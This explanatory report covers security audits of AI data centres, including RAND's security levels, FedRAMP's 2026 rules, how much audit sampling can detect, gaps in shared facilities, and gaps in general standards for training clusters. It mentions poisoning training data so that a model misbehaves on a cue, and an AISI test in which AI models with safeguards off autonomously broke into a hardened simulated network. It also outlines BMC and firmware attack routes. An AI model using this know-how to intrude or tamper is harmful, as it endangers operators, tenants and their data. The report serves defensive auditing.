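# Security Audits of AI Data Centres and National Control of Security Standards

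## What an AI data centre contains and who checks its security

An AI data centre is a facility built mainly to train or run artificial intelligence models on large numbers of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. An operator runs the facility, and tenants are the companies whose computing runs inside it. Sometimes one company is both. Vendors supply equipment, software and services to operators or tenants.

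A government agency may send confidential files to an AI data centre, and an AI developer may keep its most valuable model there. Neither can easily check the locks or the server settings, so both rely on audits. An audit is a structured check of evidence against a standard by someone other than the people who run the system. The standard is a published set of controls, and a control is a single requirement that an auditor can check, such as a rule that two authorised people must enter a server hall together.

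### The parts of the facility

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for federal agencies, released a draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, in July 2026. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), divides the computing environment into four zones, a scheme from NIST's earlier guidance on supercomputers.

The computing zone holds the accelerator chips. Fast links join the chips within a rack and a second network joins the racks, so tens of thousands of chips can work on one model. While a model trains or answers questions, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) sit in memory packaged right beside the accelerators. At this scale hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, and one failed server can halt a training run of several weeks. Engineers therefore save the model's state at intervals as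 checkpoints, from which training can resume.

The data storage zone holds checkpoints, finished models, and the text, video and audio that models learn from. It also exchanges data with the outside world. Training sets come in, and a model may retrieve information from a company's documents or a live database before answering a question.

Outside traffic enters through the access zone, where servers check the identity of users and administrators. A gateway routes model requests to the right machines, and separate data transfer nodes move bulk data in and out. Operators of high-security sites can cap the rate of these transfers.

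Administrators use the management zone to configure machines, schedule jobs and watch for intrusions. The zone also gives access to the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) in compute and storage servers. A BMC is a small computer on the main board that lets staff control the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. It can change start-up settings and install firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system. An intruder who takes over the management zone may therefore control the servers without logging in to them in the normal way.

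Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. NIST (2026) held a workshop on 22 and 23 July, where one working session covered construction, power, and physical and personnel security, and another covered the supply chain.

A data centre's perimeter and building help protect it from intruders and from eavesdroppers nearby. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, calls for double-door vestibules at every entrance so that nobody can follow a colleague in. It also calls for shielded enclosures around the racks that handle the most sensitive models, because electronics leak signals that an eavesdropper can pick up. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff could enter those areas without an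 escort, and then only in pairs.

Power and cooling depend on operational technology, the industrial computers that drive pumps, chillers and switchgear. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists cooling systems, transformers and generators as components whose loss can take a large computing cluster offline. The supply chain covers everything that comes from vendors, including chips, servers, network gear and software libraries. The research organisation RAND (2024) also includes air conditioners.

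The scope of an audit therefore matters as much as its result. A facility could meet every requirement for the four zones and still have chillers that accept commands from anyone who knows the default password.

### What an attacker could want

Model weights are usually the first thing named as needing protection in an AI data centre. RAND concentrated on them because they hold the results of the computing, data and research behind a model in a form a thief can copy. In 2024 it cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). Whoever steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but RAND thought this was harder to protect than the weights and could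 perhaps be inferred from them. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so copying them out takes a large transfer that monitoring has some chance of catching.

A checkpoint from late in a training run may be worth nearly as much as the finished weights, and a long run produces many checkpoints. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes finding an extra copy with weaker protection.

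Views differ more on training data. Guo and Tomlinson treat datasets as highly valuable because good data is expensive to collect and maintain. RAND left them out, partly because developers often scrape the material from public sources or buy it from aggregators, and so never had exclusive control of it. The research methods behind a model are also a target, but the data centre can do little to protect them on its own. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a valuable technique can leak in a brief conversation.

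Some thieves may just want the chips. According to Brookings, Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors are portable enough to smuggle, but the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

An attacker may also want to corrupt or disable a data centre's systems rather than steal from them. Thiergart and colleagues set confidentiality, integrity and availability as the objectives for the assets they protect. Theft breaches confidentiality, while an attacker who poisons the training data so that the model later misbehaves on a cue breaches integrity. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which attacks on the memory of graphics processors substantially lowered a model's accuracy. Physical attacks can breach availability, as when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged the structures and interrupted the power,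 and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage.

A defence against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. A cap on outgoing data makes it hard to steal terabytes of model weights, but it does not keep out a corrupted dataset or prevent damage to a chiller.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared facilities, where each party has a different concern. Users want their data kept private, the owner of a model wants its weights kept safe, and the operator has to protect the facility from malicious code that a tenant might run. The operator's trusted administrator has access to the servers, but the model owner does not know that person.

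### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a data centre needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, introduced the scale that later writers of AI security standards have adopted. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and had experts rate how feasible each of the 38 attack routes was for each class. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs to thwart the corresponding class of attack.

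| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and much more access | Approval by several people for sensitive access, routine sweeps for hidden devices |
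| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Hardware limits on the rate of output, no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

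Each level includes the measures of those below it. The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL1 to SL2 and a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3, which also adds insiders to the threats considered. RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system that has only reached SL2. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its class of attacker, but RAND says only that an SL5 system could plausibly claim to thwart most operations by its class.

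The experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states. The higher levels therefore rest more on informed judgement than on evidence, which is perhaps unavoidable because the relevant attacks are mostly secret.

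The 2024 report has two limits that matter for audits. It covers the theft of model weights but not sabotage, so a facility that followed it fully could still be easy to disable. RAND also did not present its lists as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Auditors need requirements precise enough to determine whether a facility passes or fails, and several groups have since begun to write them.

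In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was impossible to reach at that time. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a design for SL5 facilities that operators could build today with proven technologies. The design is for running models that are already trained, and it requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general commercial use. Thiergart and colleagues have a harder goal, a protected network in which developers can also train new models, and they aim for 2028 or 2029.

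### Who hires whom, and who sees what

RAND's SL4 list includes compliance with the "High" requirements of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. FedRAMP's chain of roles is a good model, which we can illustrate with an imaginary AI data centre called Northfield. Its operator sells computing as a cloud service. One tenant is an AI developer, and a federal agency wants to become another.

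NIST writes the standard. FedRAMP draws its requirements from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls. NIST hires nobody at Northfield and plays no part in judging it.

The next party is the accreditation body, which vouches for the competence and independence of auditors. For FedRAMP this is the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA). An audit firm must spend at least a year in A2LA's cybersecurity programme before it can seek FedRAMP's recognition. A2LA examines the technical competence of the firm's staff and checks the firm against ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies. It then makes a recommendation to FedRAMP, which decides whether to recognise the firm. According to FedRAMP, recognised firms are reviewed every year and fully reassessed on site every two years. Under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) launched in June, a firm loses recognition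 if FedRAMP does not accept its plan for correcting faults. A2LA assesses only the audit firm and gives no opinion on Northfield.

Northfield's operator writes a system security plan, which describes its security controls and how it has implemented them. Many providers use consultants to help with the plan or to write all of it, according to *FedRAMP* (2022), a guide from the audit firm Moss Adams. The operator then hires and pays the auditor. Most providers choose a firm that FedRAMP recognises, but the agency can use its own team or an unrecognised assessor instead. In that case the agency's authorising official must attest that the assessor is independent.

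The auditor reads the plan, policies and procedures, and tests whether Northfield's processes and system settings match them. It sees the facility more closely than any other outsider involved. The agency works mostly from documents, namely the operator's plan and the auditor's results.

The approving authority is the agency's authorising official, a senior federal official who weighs the risk and decides whether the agency may use the service. Under FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook*, the official records that decision in a letter to the operator and to FedRAMP. By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The agency then monitors the service through monthly and annual documents from the operator.

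The AI developer, whose weights may be the most valuable thing in the building, has no formal role in this sequence. Its contract with the operator determines what it can read. The agency's approval of Northfield's cloud service is little evidence that the developer's own software, accounts and staff are secure, unless the plan covers them.

### An audit and what people mistake for one

In the Northfield audit, auditors compare evidence with the standard and produce findings. FedRAMP calls this work "assessment". ISO/IEC 17020 uses the term "inspection", although the inspectors are often private firms with no legal powers over the company they examine.

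A certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a facility or company meets a standard. Northfield does not have one. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches how an industry scheme might certify AI developers. The developer would submit a self-assessment, a third party would audit it, a committee would review the outcome, and a public registry would list the certificate.

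An authorisation is a decision about risk, so the official may approve Northfield with several findings still open if the agency's planned use is harmless enough, or reject it after a clean audit if the data is too sensitive.

Accreditation normally applies to the auditor or test laboratory, but usage of this term varies too. Thiergart and colleagues adapt US intelligence rules for secure rooms, in which accreditation means approval of the facility itself. They assign that approval to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, so an "accredited facility" need not have been checked by anyone outside the company.

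In a penetration test, specialists attack the system with the owner's permission to find out how far they can get. Moss Adams describes it as one of the two main phases of a FedRAMP assessment, along with the testing of controls. Northfield could have every required control and still be breached by a team that finds an unexpected route. It could also pass only because the team ran out of time. RAND wants such tests, from SL3 upwards, to cover the building as well as the network.

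A regulator's inspection is based on law, unlike Northfield's audit, which is based on a contract. Mitch and colleagues outline a government-enforced scheme for developers of high-risk models in which officials could visit in person, run their own penetration tests, impose penalties and suspend operations. Congress would first have to pass new legislation. Under FedRAMP, by contrast, an operator that dislikes the terms can give up its federal customers and keep operating.

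## How a security audit of a data centre is carried out

The operator of Northfield, the imaginary data centre, hopes to win a federal agency as a tenant. In January 2027 it hires an audit firm. The site has 20,000 servers, several networks and a few hundred staff and contractors, so nobody can inspect all of it closely. The value of the audit therefore depends largely on what the operator includes in its scope and how rigorously the auditor tests it.

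### The boundary and the controls

The operator first sets the audit's boundary, which contains the machines, networks, places and outside services that the audit will cover. Under FedRAMP's June rules (FedRAMP, 2026), the boundary can include other companies' resources if they handle the agency's information or affect its security. Northfield's BMC network belongs inside the boundary, even though it stores no agency files, because whoever controls it controls the servers.

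Operators have a reason to keep the audit boundary small, since every extra system costs money to test and may produce a finding. A customer who hears that Northfield has passed an audit may assume that the audit covered everything in the building. FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring providers to publish a list of their services detailed enough for a customer to tell which ones the assessment covers without asking for confidential documents. Since November, FedRAMP has also listed the third-party resources within each service's scope on its public marketplace.

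The operator then chooses its controls based on how sensitive the agency's work is. FedRAMP used to sort services into Low, Moderate and High. According to *Time for a Change*, a summary of the reforms by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the new rules use four classes from A to D, with heavier obligations at each step. Class A is for pilots, and FedRAMP matches Class B to the old Low level and Class C, which Northfield wants, to Moderate.

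It also has to choose between two types of certification. Rev5, the older type, is built on a long list of controls from SP 800-53. The newer type, 20x, began as a pilot in 2025 and relies on Key Security Indicators, short statements of what a provider should achieve, such as restricting network traffic or logging changes. The provider checks these largely with software. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened 20x to providers generally in June and set 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications. Northfield will be one of the last providers to choose Rev5, with the agency as its sponsor.

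For example, one of Northfield's controls lets only named administrators reach the BMCs and requires them to connect through a gateway that records what they do. The operator writes down how it has implemented the control and how it checks that the control works. Under the 2026 rules, this goes into a Security Decision Record, which also holds the assessment plan and results that used to be in separate documents.

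### Collecting the evidence

SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), a companion to NIST's catalogue of controls, explains how to assess each control. It splits a control into smaller statements that an auditor can judge true or false, and gives three methods for doing so: examine, interview and test.

At Northfield the auditor examines the access policy, the list of approved administrators, the network diagram and several months of gateway records, then interviews staff. The day-shift manager describes the procedure as the policy does, but a night-shift engineer mentions that when the gateway is slow, people plug a laptop straight into a management switch. The auditor then tests the control by doing the same and trying to reach a BMC. The connection succeeds, and the gateway has no record of it.

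Reviewing the documents and testing the gateway, which works as it should, would not have revealed the fault in this control. The auditor found it because the engineer described an undocumented habit, which is a good reason to interview the people who do the work as well as their managers.

SP 800-53A gives every method a depth and a coverage. Depth is how closely the auditor looks. In a basic test the auditor knows nothing about a system's internal workings, while a comprehensive test uses detailed knowledge of them. Coverage is the number and kinds of items the auditor looks at. NIST defines basic coverage as a representative sample by type and number. Higher levels add items that are especially important to the control, or make the sample larger.

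In a 2021 draft of the current edition of its guide to assessing controls, NIST cautioned that assessments are not checklists or simple pass-or-fail exercises. This flexibility means that two competent firms can test the same control to quite different depths. In its review of the second 20x pilot, FedRAMP recorded that assessors liked the collaborative approach but were unsure how deep and how broad their testing should be. NIST's guide for assessing contractors that hold sensitive government information lets the customer set the depth and coverage of testing. A customer whose report says only "tested, no exceptions" should ask what depth and coverage were used.

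### What a sample can find

The auditor cannot open every server at Northfield, so it picks 60 of the 20,000 at random and inspects their firmware. Suppose an attacker has tampered with 40 servers. Each of those has a 0.3% chance of being in the sample (60 divided by 20,000) and a 99.7% chance of being left out. The chance that all 40 are left out is about 0.997^40, or 89%, so the auditor has only about an 11% chance of picking at least one.

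For N servers, of which K are tampered with and n are checked, the chance of picking at least one is:

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. To find the sample that gives a 95% chance, set P to 0.95 and solve for n:

n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K))

If 40 of the 20,000 servers have been tampered with, the auditor must check about 1,440, or 24 times the original sample, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the attacker needs to tamper with only one server, the auditor must check 19,000 to have the same chance of finding it.

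Checking a random sample of 60 servers works well for finding common faults. If 5% of Northfield's servers lack a firmware update because staff were careless, the sample will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But it will usually miss tampering by an intruder who alters only a handful of machines.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor's test detects tampering on every altered server it checks. If the test catches only half of them, and each miss is independent, the chance of detecting tampering with 1,440 checks falls from 95% to about 77%. In practice the misses would probably not be independent, because an attacker is likely to put the same altered firmware on all 40 machines. A test that misses it on one machine would then miss it on all of them, even if the auditor checked all 20,000 servers.

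Guo and Tomlinson note that firmware runs with high privileges, can bypass many ordinary security controls and survives a reinstallation of the operating system. An auditor who queries the operating system to find out which firmware is installed may get an answer that the attacker wrote. Reading the firmware directly from the chip and comparing it with the vendor's copy is slower but much harder to fool, provided that the vendor's copy is clean.

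The auditor can improve the chance of finding a compromised server by including in the sample servers that an attacker would prefer, such as those that store checkpoints or that an outside technician recently repaired. The auditor should still choose some servers at random, because an attacker who can guess which servers the auditor prefers will avoid those servers. The operator's staff should not choose the sample or see it in advance.

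### Findings, repairs and the decision

Besides the laptop problem, Northfield's auditor finds outdated BMC firmware on four of the 60 servers and a visitor log with missing signatures. Under SP 800-53A, the auditor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Someone must then grade the failures, usually by how likely an attacker is to exploit each one and how much damage would follow. The laptop problem gets a high grade because it leads to control of the servers, and the visitor log gets a low one.

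Grading each audit finding separately can understate the risk when findings combine. For example, a visitor who never signed in and a management switch that accepts any laptop are more serious together than their separate grades would show, because an unrecorded visitor could connect to the switch. A good auditor will point this out, but most reporting forms have no obvious place for it.

Finding four outdated servers in a sample of 60 suggests that there are around 1,300 across the site, though with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 400 to 3,200. Updating only those four would close the finding in the audit record but leave nearly all the outdated servers unfixed.

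The operator then writes a repair plan, which US agencies call a plan of action and milestones. It lists each weakness, the person responsible, the deadline and any temporary protection. FedRAMP traditionally allowed 30 days to fix a high-risk weakness, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. Northfield disables the unused sockets on its management switches within a week, and the auditor comes back to try the laptop again. The firmware updates take longer because each server has to go offline temporarily.

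The assessor then writes the report. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), this is an overall summary that includes failures and any points on which the assessor and the provider disagree. The provider puts the summary into its own certification package. Auditors used to be able to submit applications for their clients, but FedRAMP ended this because it confused people about who was responsible for the contents. The provider is now responsible for everything in the package, including what consultants wrote. During the assessment, the provider may take advice from the assessor unless the advice would probably compromise the assessor's objectivity.

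FedRAMP also limits how old the evidence can be. The provider must have checked the package within the previous seven days, and for Classes B to D the independent assessment must be no more than three months old. If it is older, an assessor can review what has changed since, but after nine months Northfield would need a new full assessment.

After reading the package, the agency's authorising official accepts the risk from Northfield's unfinished firmware updates for routine work but keeps the agency's most sensitive files elsewhere. The agency sends its signed letter to FedRAMP, and Northfield can then apply for what FedRAMP now calls a certification, which other agencies are expected to accept largely as it stands. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), in a preview of the rules, barred agencies from adding security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need.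 Relying on the first assessment saves providers from repeating the same audit for each customer, but it also means that any weaknesses in that assessment can affect other agencies.

Monitoring starts once the agency begins using the service. Under FedRAMP's rules, a Class C provider needs a new independent assessment at least once a year and sends regular reports in between. Providers once had to report every security incident, however minor, within an hour. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the deadline now varies with the service's class and a severity rating from N1, for minimal effect on customers, to N5. A provider that wants to drop to a lower class or leave the programme should give 120 days' notice.

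The new rules already apply to new 20x applicants. They become compulsory for Rev5 on 1 January 2027, but providers that are already certified have until their first independent assessment after that date to comply.

### What the main schemes examine

Northfield's private customers will probably not see the FedRAMP package. They are more likely to receive a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a certificate for the building, which all cover different things.

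The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants developed SOC 2, an audit in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls for security and, if the company wishes, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. In a Type I report, the firm judges whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a given date. In a Type II report, it also judges whether they worked over a period of months, and lists its tests and the exceptions it found. Each company writes its own controls to meet the institute's general criteria, so two companies can both receive clean reports but have quite different protections.

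ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages information security. The auditor checks whether the company identifies its risks, chooses controls to address them and corrects its mistakes. The standard's annex lists 93 controls, and the company must justify any that it leaves out. A certificate may cover the whole company or a single office, so a customer should read the scope printed on it.

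EN 50600 is a European series of standards for data centre buildings, and ISO/IEC 22237 is the international series based on it. They cover construction, power, cooling, cabling and physical security, so an inspection against them reveals very little about who can log in to the servers. A facility can aim for one of four availability classes, which reflect how well its power and cooling withstand failures. The standards also define four protection classes for areas of the site, from places open to the public to rooms that only selected staff with a specific need may enter.

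| Scheme | What it examines | What it produces | Period covered | Depth of testing | Who may read it | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of a service company's controls | Accountant's report | One date | Checks that controls exist and suit their purpose | Customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement | None fixed; a Type II report usually follows |
| SOC 2 Type II | Design and operation of those controls | Report with tests and exceptions | Usually 3 to 12 months | Samples records from the whole period | As for Type I | Usually every year |
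| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the organisation manages security risk | Certificate and a separate audit report | State at the visit, with past records | Document review, then interviews and samples on site | Anyone may see the certificate; the report normally stays with the company | Three years, with yearly check-up audits |
| EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 | Building, power, cooling, cabling and physical security | Usually a certificate naming the class reached | The design, or the building as inspected | Review of plans and a site inspection | The certificate is usually public; the report stays with the operator | Set by the certifier, often two or three years |
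| FedRAMP, 2026 rules | A cloud service for federal agencies | Certification package, which supports agencies' authorisations | Recent assessment, then continuing reports | Varies by class; control tests for Rev5, largely automated checks for 20x | The list of services is public; agencies request the rest | Independent assessment every year, optional for Class A |

An AI developer that rents space at Northfield can ask for the SOC 2 report and will probably get it, but it has no similar claim to the FedRAMP package. Agencies are in a stronger position, because a provider that refuses an agency access to the package has to tell FedRAMP within five business days.

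An audit under one scheme can partly count towards another. FedRAMP accepts a SOC 2 Type II report from the past 12 months as the basis for a Class A certification, but the provider must still explain how it meets FedRAMP's own rules, which describe writing "see SOC 2 report" as "not particularly helpful".

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed the most widely used security standards, including SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53, and concluded that they remain a sound basis for security but were not designed for facilities that train AI models. An auditor can follow one of these standards fully without checking who can copy a model checkpoint.

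### When three companies share the work

Northfield's operator runs both the building and the servers. In many other data centres, a landlord owns the building, a cloud company rents a hall and fills it with servers, and an AI developer rents the servers. Each of the three has its own auditor. The landlord is responsible for the walls, guards, power and cooling; the cloud company for the servers and networks; and the developer for its software, accounts and model weights.

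Each company also relies on the others, and audit reports have standard ways to reflect this. A SOC 2 report can leave out a supplier's work (the carve-out method) and list the controls that the supplier should have. It can also list controls that the customer must operate for the whole arrangement to be secure. Both practices are sensible, since an auditor hired by one company often has no right to inspect another. But when two companies' reports each assign the same job to the other company, neither report covers it.

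Suppose a cooling contractor has to repair a pump inside the hall where the developer keeps its model weights. The developer wants two authorised people to accompany any outsider in that hall. The landlord's auditor checks that the contractor had a work order and a badge, and notes in the report that tenants must supervise visitors inside their own halls. The cloud company's auditor leaves out physical access because the landlord manages the doors and guards. The developer's auditor leaves out the whole building because the cloud company provides it.

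Three audit reports on a data centre may all list no problems even though a contractor spent two hours alone beside the servers, because none of the auditors was assigned to check for that. This gap is hard to see in any one report, since each describes its own scope accurately.

The same thing can happen with failed disks, remote connections to the cooling system, or the account that a server vendor uses for repairs. To find such gaps, somebody has to list every control, note which company operates it and which audit tests it, and look for controls with no operator or no audit. The AI developer has the most to lose if its weights leak, so it has the best reason to draw up the list. It will need contracts that give it access to the landlord's audit report as well as the cloud company's. If no audit covers a control, the developer can pay for a test or ask one of the other companies to widen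 the scope of its audit.

FedRAMP's approach of including third-party resources in the assessment helps here, but only for the service that the agency buys.

### Why a result ages

Northfield's audit describes the site in the spring of 2027, but the site will change. If staff replace 200 failed servers a month, then after a year up to 2,400 of the 20,000 machines may be ones the auditor could not have sampled. Administrators also join and leave, and new models and datasets arrive.

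Guo and Tomlinson criticise traditional auditing for relying on "point-in-time snapshots" while AI systems change through frequent model updates and continuous learning. They want automatic logs wherever data is handled, and a record of each dataset from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. They concede that this is a serious engineering problem, because the logging must not slow the computing.

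A SOC 2 Type II report covers several months rather than a single date, but it does not cover anything after that period ends. Customers who need later assurance often get a bridge letter, an unaudited statement from the company's own management that nothing important has changed.

An audit's result can also go out of date even when nothing at the site has changed. Researchers find flaws in software that was thought safe, and attackers learn to use them. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the publication of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen steeply since 2018. A server that was fully up to date on the day of the audit may be open to attack a week later.

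Attackers also improve, and recently they have done so very fast because of AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network without human help.

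That network, Zero Energy, resembles a system that has been through part of an audit. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose builders had modelled the likely threats and put the design through a security review. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weak route built in for the models to find.

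GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its test networks before.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI tested OpenAI's models with their usual safeguards against this kind of use switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real data centre should have people who notice 15 hours of strange activity and cut the intruder off. Zero Energy was also an ordinary company network, with none of the isolation that RAND recommends for the most sensitive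 AI systems. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model could break into a well-run AI data centre.

The findings of a penetration test can go out of date within months. Suppose human specialists had attacked Northfield in April 2026 and given up after two weeks. Their report would still accurately describe what they could do in that time. By December, it would be weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, because that attacker can afford to try the same network dozens of times. The model's median run cost less than $200, while RAND gives the amateur attackers in its lowest class a budget of $1,000. However, amateurs cannot currently get that model without its safeguards.

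It is unclear how long this will last. That depends partly on models with downloadable weights, because anyone who runs one can remove its safeguards. AISI reported in July that these models trailed the leading ones in its cyber tests by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025, but cautioned that they might not match the most recent jumps in capability. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

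A yearly penetration test now looks too infrequent for Northfield. The operator could have AI models attack a copy of its network every month at modest cost, and use human testers for the building, the staff and anything too delicate for AI models to test. It should also test whether its own security team notices the attacks, which AISI's experiment could not measure.

### What automated evidence can replace

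FedRAMP's 20x reform is meant to prevent stale evidence by having providers write software that keeps checking whether each Key Security Indicator holds. Class B providers should have at least one automated method for each indicator, while Class C providers must have two and Class D providers four. In a preview of the 2026 rules, FedRAMP describes a similar change for assessors, from reviewing static documents towards checking processes and outcomes.

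For some kinds of evidence, automated checks are better than periodic audits. Software can read the settings of all 20,000 servers every hour, so auditors don't have to rely on a sample for anything it can read. If someone opens the management network to laptops one night, an alarm can go off that night instead of the change going unnoticed until the next audit. Automated checks also remove the rush to tidy up before the auditor arrives, which participants in the 20x pilot welcomed.

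Servers can support attestation, in which a device sends a cryptographically signed report of its hardware and the software it is running. The report is hard to forge without the device's secret key. Guo and Tomlinson favour building such checks into a data centre from the start, so that users and operators can see the results continuously.

Hourly checks at Northfield would, however, produce 480,000 results a day. With a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, the security team would have 480 false alarms to investigate each day. A tired team may start to ignore alarms, including a real one.

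Automated audit software can collect little data from some parts of the network. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the fast links between accelerators often lack any point at which a security tool could inspect the traffic. Standard monitoring may also be unable to keep up with the volume. An automated report can therefore omit the traffic between servers even when it describes the servers accurately.

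Software also checks only what someone programmed it to check. A check that every administrator has a second login factor will pass even if an administrator lends the device to a colleague. If Northfield's programmers did not know about the laptop habit, they would not have written a check for it. The requirement for two or four methods helps only if the methods can fail independently. For example, two programs that read the same log will both be wrong if an intruder alters it.

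The operator writes and runs these programs, but the auditor still has as much to do. The auditor must establish whether each check measures the right thing, whether it covers every machine inside the boundary, and what happens when it fails. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* (2025), written for the second pilot, required regular assessments of whether the checking programme was effective and complete. One good way to test the programme is to change a setting on a few servers without warning and time how long the operator takes to notice.

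Much of the work still needs people on site to try the doors, look for hidden devices in the racks, watch how guards treat a confident stranger, and talk to the night shift. People also have to decide where the boundary should run and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification under its new 20x approach on 2 November 2026, so no provider at that level has yet been through a yearly reassessment. For a site like Northfield, the most reliable arrangement for now is probably to use software to monitor the settings all year and have the auditor use its visits to check what software cannot detect.

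## Security requirements written for AI data centres

The AI developer at Northfield wants to know whether anyone could steal or corrupt the model it is training there. A clean result under FedRAMP, SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 would leave much of that question unanswered. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation published a gap analysis of the simplest case, a data centre that one company owns, occupies alone and uses only to train the most capable models. The foundation found six areas where the assumptions behind the general standards do not hold even in that case.

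### Six gaps in the general standards

Data centre defences usually sit at the edge, where traffic enters and leaves, but most traffic in a training cluster stays inside because the accelerators have to combine their results repeatedly as the model learns. SP 800-53 requires an organisation to monitor traffic at its outer boundary and at key points within. An auditor who tests Northfield's firewalls might mark that control as satisfied without examining the network between the accelerators, which often has no point where a tool could inspect traffic. The auditor can get better evidence at the ends of the links by tracing every route out of the accelerator network, comparing the operator's diagram with the actual cables and switch settings, and trying to reach a server reserved for one job from a server running another.

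An intruder in the management network can spread from one machine to the whole cluster through the BMCs, the job scheduler or the software that updates firmware. The Foundation recommends that operators class this network as Tier 0, the label security teams use for systems that control all the others. Northfield's auditor has already shown that a laptop could reach a BMC. To test how far an intruder could spread from there, the auditor could next try one BMC's password on 100 others. If it works on all of them, a thief probably needs only one password to control 20,000 servers.

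Accelerators, network cards and switches all run their own firmware, which an attacker could alter. Few companies make this equipment, so buyers have little leverage to demand better security. An auditor would need a list of every component that runs firmware, with the version installed on each. The auditor could also test a spare accelerator directly by trying to install an altered firmware file and then an old version with a known flaw, both of which the accelerator should reject.

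Checkpoints are hard to protect because each one is a portable copy of the model, and engineers need quick access to them when a run fails. A run that saves its state every two hours for 90 days produces 1,080 checkpoints. The Foundation found that existing standards do not sufficiently cover their integrity or who may read them. The auditor should see a list of every place where checkpoints are stored, including backups and test machines, and check that old ones have been deleted. To test integrity, the auditor can change a few bytes in a dummy checkpoint and ask the engineers to resume training from it. If training resumes without an alarm, an attacker could tamper with a real checkpoint undetected.

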